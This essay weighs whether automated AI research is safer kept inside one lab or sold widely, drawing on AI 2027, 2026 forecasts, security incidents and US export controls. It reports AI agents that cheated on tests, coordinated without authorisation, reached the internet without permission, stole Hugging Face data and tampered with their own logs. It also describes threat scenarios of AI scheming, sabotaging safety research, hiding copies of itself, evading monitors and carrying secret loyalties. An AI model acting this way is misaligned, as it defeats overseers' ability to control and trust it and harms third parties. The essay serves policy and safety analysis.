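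In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. It sells Agent-1 in early 2026, after competitors have caught up with its previous model. In January 2027 it keeps the next model, Agent-2, to itself. It cites the danger, but AI 2027 says the real reason is that it wants to concentrate on internal research. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February. OpenBrain and China's leading company, DeepCent, then both have the model, and everyone else has to wait.

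The table shows how fast OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress compared with the same company working without AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods, not more chips.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Copies at work | Algorithmic progress | OpenBrain's best model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not stated | 1.5 times as fast | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Thousands by March | 3 times | Agent-1 |
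| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 | 4 times | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 times | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 | 50 times | Agent-3-mini |

In AI 2027, a fictional lab called OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to customers in July, about four months after it has Agent-3. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper, but still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. OpenBrain releases it only after its American rivals start selling something close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January.

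In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by September. OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 50 times the normal speed, so two months of its work equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

The acceleration doesn't depend on hoarding, because the copies would speed up OpenBrain's research even if other firms rented copies too. Running 250,000 copies takes only 6% of the company's compute in June. OpenBrain could rent out another 250,000 using another 6%. If that came from the 25% it uses for experiments, experiment compute would fall by about a quarter.

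The conclusions about power depend on hoarding. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion essay, predicts that if people manage to align the AI, power will by default go to a few dozen or so technology leaders and members of the US executive branch. That is much less likely if ten companies have the same automated researcher. The essay also describes the AI 2027 scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, so it treats slower progress as more likely.

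Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar assumption in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a leading lab to run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers soon after it first automated research, and to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also expected the US government to have its own project for building such systems by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the labs to protect their weights and methods from China because he thought a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time for safety work. His plan therefore fails if the methods leak, even if the lab never sells its automated researchers.

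### Many users and slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Inventors may move quickly, but firms need decades to reorganise their work around an invention. On this view, many organisations will have automated researchers. A lab that keeps the best one to itself for six months won't gain much power, because power comes from putting technology to use.

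Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few trusted developers, since one failure could then affect everyone. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks. That advice depends on their assumption about speed, because if a few months of exclusive research could give one lab an overwhelming lead, the rest of society might not have time to adapt.

Epoch AI's economic research also points to broad use, since Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary work. But GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of automation and economic growth, treats the economy as a whole, without competing labs, so it can't show whether one lab would pull ahead.

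*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November debate in which Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even a 20% chance is high enough that someone who agrees with Erdil should worry about who holds the automated researchers.

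### Scenarios of both kinds

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, covers both hoarding and spread in five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes progress fast or progress stays gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI.

In "Plateau", progress is gradual and many organisations have good models. In one ending, a leading company makes a breakthrough in 2027. Rivals hire away its researchers, and four months later a company that publishes its weights has a comparable model. That company releases the weights with protections against misuse, which outsiders break by December. A wave of cyberattacks follows, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models. In the other ending, progress stalls, and open models keep prices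 low and AI widely available.

In "Big AI," a few companies instead sell capable agents while the United States restricts open models. Customers can use the agents but don't control them. In one ending, these companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

CFG built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It left out worlds with powerful open weights and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy than the ones with misuse. The scenarios therefore can't show that publishing powerful weights usually ends badly.

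### How the forecasts compare with 2026

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that a leading lab would withhold a model and cite danger as the reason, but this happened nine months earlier than in the story, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since limited its own staff's use of new models too, whereas OpenBrain, the lab in the story, freely uses Agent-2, the model it withholds.

So far, the story has been wrong about the size of the leading lab's lead. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's capability index in November and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index. One of the two companies may have a much better unreleased model, but there is no public sign of the three-to-nine-month lead in the story. The story also put China's DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026. Raschka estimates that in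 December, China's best real model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

Selling has also brought in more money than AI 2027 forecast. The scenario put OpenBrain's 2026 revenue at $35 billion, and Anthropic earned almost half of that in the third quarter alone. OpenBrain therefore has less to lose by withholding a model than Anthropic does. Anthropic was also selling shares to the public in November, and new shareholders may not want it to give up that revenue.

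Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. But the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by Lifland and Kokotajlo's own estimate, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of the forecast, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction accounted for much of the higher overall grade. The research speedup matters far more than benchmark scores to the question of hoarding.

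Aschenbrenner was right that the labs would keep their best training methods secret. He also thought this would make it much harder for open models to compete, but they have stayed within a few months of the closed ones. He expected the leading American labs to become part of a government project, and they are still private companies, although the date he gave hasn't arrived.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the close competition among leading labs and the amount of human help that research agents needed at OpenAI and Google in 2026. It fits less well with the twelvefold growth of Anthropic's quarterly revenue in a year. Firms are clearly buying AI quickly, but they may still take decades to reorganise around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor forecast.

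CFG's "Plateau" scenario wrongly had progress flattening by late 2026. Its assumption that rivals catch up in four months looks realistic, and four months may even be too long, given how soon GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at hacking. The "Big AI" scenario is closer to the 2026 market, except that Chinese companies still publish strong models. No lab is known to be at least a year ahead, which is CFG's threshold for a clear front-runner.

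### The November 2026 update

An outside assessment of Anthropic changed the *AI 2027* forecasters' minds about the scenario's research speedup, which by autumn 2026 had seemed to be its weakest part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic's private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

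Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The redactions hide some of the information that would show how valuable the lab's automated researchers are. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR judged that the company's July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

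*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains step by step why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.
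2. Better methods take both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't increase, the labour has to grow by the square of the speedup, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's estimate is about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumption in its second step. Her estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed in August with only high-level supervision. Even if that work took no time, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast to get a tenfold speedup overall. However,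 automation was rising quickly, and the October systems were probably better.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate from METR's findings that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They calculate that the speedup puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

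A rougher calculation gives a smaller margin. In *AI 2027*, algorithms account for about half of all progress, so for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain passes that level around January 2027, when it moves from Agent-1 to Agent-2. That would put Anthropic about two months ahead.

The update mainly forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that it would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues now all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give dates from February 2027, using their full model with METR's estimate of the speedup, to mid-2028, using the trend in what staff report. Much of the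 evidence comes from Anthropic, so the methods aren't independent.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028. The forecasts then moved later, and Kokotajlo came to expect fully automated coding in late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought that forward to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August, and the large change came in November. The group now wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement like the one in its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which also proposes research transparency.

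Anthropic's speedup came while it was selling models to anyone who could pay, which supports the view that a lab can accelerate without hoarding its models. But the staff's 12-fold figure is for internal models, so the months of exclusive use may still matter. If Anthropic is accelerating and its competitors aren't, it should pull ahead in 2027. The near tie with OpenAI in November suggests either that OpenAI is accelerating too or that the speedup hasn't yet affected the models on sale.

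### *AI 2027* with a one-month delay

If OpenBrain sold every model one month after its own researchers got it, and the scenario's other assumptions stayed the same, Agent-2 would go on sale in February 2027 and Agent-3 in April. OpenBrain's American rivals together have about half of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20%, so they could make good use of Agent-3. In the original scenario, they don't approach OpenBrain's January level until July, and then ask the government to slow OpenBrain down. They would have much less reason to ask if they could buy Agent-3 in April.

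The government's plans change too. In the original, officials prepare to seize the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is in danger, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute to 50%. That makes less sense if the rivals are doing similar research with the same model. Officials also come under pressure sooner, because in the original OpenBrain still hadn't released Agent-2 in May and few people had lost their jobs to it. In October, America's allies have no reason to be outraged that they saw only obsolete models.

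China still has a reason to steal Agent-2, because a customer can't run unlimited copies or change the weights. DeepCent might also distil Agent-3 once it is on sale. But AI 2027 attributes DeepCent's slower pace mainly to a shortage of chips, and buying access wouldn't give the company enough compute to catch up.

A delay of the same length gives OpenBrain a larger lead in capability as research speeds up. A month of exclusive use is worth four months of ordinary algorithmic progress in March, ten months in June and more than four years in September. To keep that lead small, OpenBrain would have to shorten the delay to a few days by autumn, which would leave almost no time for safety tests.

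Agent-4 is still misaligned, because its goals come from its training and not from who can buy it. In the original scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using it, and executives object that DeepCent is only two months behind. If OpenBrain sells Agent-4 in October, other companies will be using it for research by the time the government considers stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels close to a robust prediction, and more than 30 runs of a game that starts at that point have ended in very different ways. With a one-month release, the players would have several American companies to stop instead of one.

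## Is automated AI research safer in few hands or in many?

Keeping automated researchers inside one lab reduces some dangers and increases others. A government trying to stop a dangerous AI system would rather deal with one company than with ten, but people who fear that company might prefer ten. Much depends on how the research would otherwise spread, because a lab can cut off API customers but can't recall published weights.

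### Losing control of the AI

People lose control of an AI system when it acts against their wishes and they can no longer correct or stop it. One argument for having few projects is that each additional project adds to the risk of this happening. Suppose each project that builds a powerful automated researcher has a 5% chance of losing control of it. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one loses control is about 23%. To bring this down to 5%, each project would have to cut its risk to about 1%.

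The projects may not be independent, though. If they train similar systems in similar ways, they could all fail for the same reason, and extra projects would then add less risk. Renting out one lab's automated researcher also doesn't create new projects unless customers use it to build powerful models of their own. And a single project that nobody outside can check might have a risk well above 5%, and would be no safer than the five projects if its risk reached 23%.

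Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect that secrecy increases the risk. A company that sells a model has strong reasons to make it safe, because it must protect its reputation and please its customers. Those reasons are weaker for a model that only its own staff use. AI researchers commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Staff might also come to rely on an internal system before the company discovers what it can do.

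In one of their two main threat scenarios, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and lets it manage more of the work. Ethics reviews and arguments among staff then slow it down. Each time the system quietly gets around an obstacle, it makes more progress, and this reinforces the behaviour. Eventually it starts scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. It might sabotage safety research, hide copies of itself or alter the tools that monitor it.

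Rapid progress would make such a system harder to catch. Stix and colleagues calculate that if AI raised the yearly improvement in training efficiency from threefold to ninefold, a company could make a year's progress in six months. The company might then replace each system before anyone had properly examined it.

If the company sold the system instead, thousands of customers might notice odd behaviour that its own staff had missed. But if the system were scheming, it would be running in thousands of firms before anyone noticed.

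### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working separately on security tests. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet without permission and obtained private information from Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour.

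OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the main model involved was an internal-only research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributes the break-in largely to agents trying to cheat on the tests by finding the answers elsewhere. This is very different from the patient scheming that Stix and colleagues describe, but the agents did work around restrictions and cooperate in ways nobody had authorised.

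OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't recognise how serious it was. Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alarm at OpenAI led the company to its own agents, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Outsiders then had to wait for the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. It published the report on 26 August, five weeks after disclosing its involvement. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the incident, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Researchers told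 Axios that better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

METR wants future investigators to have much deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes two of its proposals. Investigators would search a model's training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour and run experiments that leave out parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

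The incident supports the worry about internal models that outsiders can't examine, but it doesn't show that selling a model makes it safe. OpenAI was running the tests partly to decide what safeguards its models needed before release, so a lab that sold all its models would have to run similar tests. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already buy, also took part in the intrusion.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. This fits the argument that every extra project is another chance for an accident. It also suggests that the projects share some weaknesses, which would mean their risks aren't independent.

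### Seizing power

Even if an AI system does exactly what it is told, the people giving the orders may be dangerous. In the other main scenario from Stix and colleagues, a company's AI research accelerates through better software alone, without new data centres, so outsiders see no warning signs. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the best system and gradually start using it for their own ends, perhaps to manipulate officials or plan complicated schemes. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

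*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a country. A traditional coup needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, the plotters need fewer people. Two of the dangers are exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful systems, and secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve its users but covertly serves someone else. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which an employee tampers with one model's training to give it a secret loyalty, which later models inherit.

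Selling automated researchers reduces the danger from exclusive access. Courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival firms could use similar systems to investigate a suspected plot or defend themselves against one. But selling could make secret loyalties more dangerous, because an army might unknowingly buy and install a system trained to help the plotters. It could test the system first, but it couldn't inspect the training, and the system might behave well during tests.

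Having several independent suppliers helps with both problems, because a buyer can use one company's system to check another's. Customers who all buy from the same lab can't do this, however many of them there are.

However, a small number of suppliers might collude, since three companies could agree to share power much more easily than three hundred could. They might also fight, or support opposing political factions. Countries could come into conflict too. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expect this might threaten or attack it first. Countries with similar systems have less reason to strike early, but only if they know their systems are similar, and they can't be sure of that if the best systems are secret.

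Wider access also gives powerful tools to more people who might attempt a coup. But their opponents would have similar tools, which would not be true if the plotters controlled the only advanced system.

A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup could lead to loss of control over AI. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. Limiting advanced AI to one group to keep it under control could therefore backfire if that group attempts a coup.

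### Helping attackers and defenders

Criminals and hostile states don't need to build advanced AI if they can buy or download it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in 2025 that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced cyber operations. It expected most other groups to use commercial and open-source models.

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop well-resourced attackers from using the model. ISACA's *AI-driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that used Anthropic's Claude to carry out 80–90% of each operation. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion.

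In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine widely available hacking software with cheap open models or API access from illegal resellers. Resellers weaken a lab's control over who uses its models, because the lab may have checked only the original customer.

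The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect, though future tools might be stealthier. AI mainly made the attackers faster and more persistent, and lowered their costs. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms couldn't keep up with demand, though others disagreed.

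Defenders use AI too. In early November the head of the NCSC said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in its core software in one month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC reported the rise three weeks later, so the evidence that attackers are gaining covers only a few months.

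A fix also helps only once an organisation installs it, and many are slow to do so. An NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued in September that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. Chismon didn't consider automated defences mature enough to rely on, and expected AI to favour attackers at least in the short term.

If a lab gives its best model to defenders first, defenders have time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get something similar. The head start could be about half a year, based on how far open-weight models lag in cybersecurity. The head start helps organisations with access and skilled staff much more than those that neglect basic security.

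Misuse could be harder to counter in biology. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while vaccines have to be made and given to each person. If automated researchers made biological weapons much easier to design, selling the researchers widely would be far more dangerous than the cyberattacks of 2026 suggest.

Those cyberattacks didn't require an automated AI researcher. If labs kept automated researchers to themselves, attackers would still have the open models they already use, but they might not be able to improve them. A buyer could use an automated researcher to train an open model to hack better, or to remove its safeguards. A lab that sells one would therefore have to monitor what customers build with it as well as what they ask it to do directly.

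### Racing

A lab with a long lead can stop for safety work without a rival overtaking it. In the earlier example of two labs with equal compute, the leader's three-month lead shrank to nine days when it immediately sold its automated researcher, which would leave it little of the time it might have spent on safety.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A leading lab that kept its automated researcher in-house could pause that long without losing its lead, but one that sold it immediately would fall behind before the two weeks ended. OpenAI paused without a publicly known lead of three months, so a serious incident can make a lab pause even when it risks losing ground.

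A lab with a lead won't necessarily use it for safety. It might use the time to get even further ahead, especially if it believes the first lab to reach some level of AI will win everything. Stix and colleagues expect this belief to make companies hide their best systems, and rivals who can't see how far ahead the leader is may assume the gap is large and rush to close it.

Keeping automated researchers exclusive also makes winning more valuable. Suppose two labs are competing and a safety delay would reduce one lab's chance of finishing first by 30 percentage points. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, the delay lowers that lab's expected payoff by 30. If the winner sells its researcher, and as a result gets 60 while the loser gets 40, the delay lowers it by only 6. A lab that values the extra safety at 10 would therefore delay only if the winner sells.

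The lower stakes might not help if selling also brings many more labs into the race, because a single careless lab could cause a disaster. Compute limits how many could join. A small company that rents an automated researcher still can't afford frontier training runs, so selling mainly brings back competitors that already have large data centres. Publishing the weights could bring in more competitors, including governments with spare chips.

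### Who can do safety research?

Many AI safety researchers work outside the leading lab. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from the summer of 2026, argues that they could soon fall far behind the lab's own staff because they can't use the same models. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. It uses numbers from an AI Futures Project forecasting model to estimate how much AI would speed up software research for each group.

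| Date in the forecast | Lab staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times as fast | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

With a three-month lag, the lab's staff go from working 1.4 times as fast as outsiders to about 20 times as fast in less than a year. Outside groups with ten times as many researchers would then do only half as much work as the lab. These speeds are highly speculative, and according to the post they probably overstate the gap, because much outside research would benefit less from AI than software development does.

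Safeguards can limit what researchers do with a model even when they can buy it. Researchers who commented on the post in mid-2026 complained that safeguards on Claude models blocked legitimate work. One said that restrictions on hacking had become "a huge issue" for their research on controlling AI systems. A METR employee wrote that always working under Claude Fable's safeguards would badly limit METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. Apollo Research, the safety organisation behind the report by Stix and colleagues, had no access to Fable without its strict limits on AI research.

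OpenAI, by contrast, let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards before it went on sale. A lab can therefore give safety researchers better access to an unreleased model than they would get as ordinary customers.

The access outsiders need depends on what they want to do. A researcher who wants AI to write code or check an argument can use an ordinary API. Someone studying whether a model is scheming may need to see the model's internal activity or train it further. Even a customer who can afford millions of queries might not be able to do either.

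Outside researchers who have only a public model can look for bad behaviour and test remedies, but they can't know whether a stronger internal model behaves the same way. With inside access, METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and researchers from METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face agents. But the companies set the terms of that access, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

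One commenter argues that most safety work will take place outside the leading lab when it matters most, because safety researchers are spread across many organisations and only one can be the leader. The leading lab might also limit its best model to a small group of its own staff. If the commenter is right, keeping the model secret would deprive the world of much of its safety research, however careful the leading lab was.

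The case for keeping automated research inside the lab is strongest if the most useful safety work requires secret training data or huge amounts of compute that outsiders can't get. It is also stronger if safety discoveries would help rivals build more powerful models. But these are reasons to choose outside researchers carefully, and the lab could give those researchers special access without selling to everyone.

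### Which assumptions tip the balance?

Automated AI research looks safer in few hands if making AI reliably follow people's intentions is difficult but possible with several months of extra work, because a leader could use its lead to do that work. If the problem needs many years, no likely lead is long enough, and the best reason to have few projects is that governments could more easily stop them. If the problem is easy, people become the main danger, and the case for several independent suppliers is stronger.

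Views on misuse depend on whether people expect defenders to keep up with attackers. Those who expect AI to find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them should be fairly comfortable with wide access to cyber capabilities. But anyone who thinks a rented AI researcher will help design a dangerous biological virus should want strict limits on sales, and should object even more to publishing the model's weights.

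Anyone who wants one lab to keep the best automated researchers has to trust it to use its lead for safety work and not to use its power for its own benefit. Anthropic's limits on its own staff are some evidence that a lab will slow down voluntarily, but the Hugging Face incident is evidence that even a lab with good intentions can miss what its systems are doing. Anyone who doubts the leader's motives or competence has reason to want outside access and rival suppliers, even if some misuse results.

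How close the labs are in capability also matters. If two nearly tied labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, both kept their automated researchers to themselves, outsiders could no longer observe the most important systems, but neither lab would gain the long lead that is supposed to give it time to work on safety.

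## Which government controls limit the spread of weights and automated research?

Whether a lab keeps or sells an automated researcher depends partly on what governments allow. Governments can forbid sales to foreigners, keep chips from rival labs abroad, or make a lab account for systems it never sells. By December 2026, American federal and state governments had tried all three, though officials never enforced the most ambitious federal rule.

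### What can a government control?

Chips are the easiest target for controls because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Still, SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the controls, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Model weights are harder to contain than chips because a thief can copy them onto as many computers as there are to run them.

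Controls on weights mostly bind companies that obey the law. They can make theft harder by stopping a lab from storing its model in a badly guarded data centre overseas, but they do little once somebody has a copy of the weights.

Remote use is simpler to stop because a lab can close an account in minutes, but identifying the customer is difficult. The illegal resellers who supplied attackers with API access in 2026 could supply a foreign lab too.

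Distillation is harder to police because a rival's queries can look like any other user's, and American courts have little power over a company in Beijing. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that a crackdown on distillation, together with the chip rules, threatened Chinese model development. Even so, a government has to rely largely on the labs to detect distillation. Chip limits help indirectly, because a company that distills a model still needs compute.

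American export controls generally do not cover published information, and nobody can take back a paper once rivals have read it. By keeping their best training methods secret, the leading labs have probably limited the spread of research through publication more than any government has.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced AI chips and model weights could go. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). The count included later training such as fine-tuning.

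Officials would by default have refused requests to send weights to most of the world. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have used an exception if they met security requirements. They could then have stored weights in any country except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The control also applied to foreign models trained on chips made with American technology.

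The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 because controlling weaker models would have achieved little. Their weights were already stored all over the world, and foreign developers had similar models. Government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The bureau used compute as a stand-in for ability because, for a given design, more training compute tends to produce a better model. It promised to consider better measures if any appeared.

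Open weights needed no licence. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold and judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks.

Another exemption would have lifted the licence requirement for a closed model once a more powerful open model was published, since nobody would then have much reason to steal the closed one. With open models about three months behind, as in December 2026, the control would have covered a typical frontier model for only about three months after launch. It would have covered an unreleased model for longer if that model was further ahead of open models.

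The rule put no new restrictions on using a model through an application or an API, so a hospital in Brazil could have rented a hundred automated researchers running in an American data centre. Foreign staff at American labs could also have kept working with the weights. US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as a "deemed export", but the rule exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the friendly places.

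The rule also limited chips. Through 2027, most other countries could each have licensed chips with a total processing performance of 790 million units, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. More would have been available for data centres that passed a security review.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but it didn't formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rescission also removed the export category for model weights.

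### When frontier models need less compute

Even if the diffusion rule had survived, it would not have covered most of Anthropic's recent models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

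backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training. A commenter there notes that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. The rule might therefore still have covered the two models that worried officials most.

A fixed threshold on training compute catches fewer models of a given ability as training methods improve. If better software doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026. To keep catching models of that ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to about a thirtieth of its original level. The lower threshold would cover many more models, including some no better than those anyone can download. Automated research would make the problem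 worse. If it made progress ten times as fast, the regulator would have to halve the threshold every two weeks.

Distillation also weakens the threshold. The diffusion rule did not count the collection and curation of training data toward the threshold, so a small model trained on a stronger model's answers could probably have gained much of the stronger model's ability while staying far below it.

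backslashN fears that international agreements based on monitoring large data centres could fail, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous AI. Anthropic's disclosure doesn't establish that. Labs use most of their compute on experiments, so a company that trains a model with fewer than 10^26 operations may have used many times more to work out how. It also needs chips to run thousands of copies of an automated researcher. Limits on a company's total compute should therefore hold up better than a threshold for one training run.

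Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have published. It tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. An export rule based on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model a good researcher.

### Chips that Chinese companies buy or rent

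The United States first loosened its chip controls in 2026 and then tightened them. In January it began to review some sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips. Sellers had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote use.

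On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. Quartz (2026) reports that the concern was Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. This opening appeared when the government stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

A Chinese company could also rent chips instead of buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. It also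 requires licences to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies don't need one if the exporter reports the shipments.

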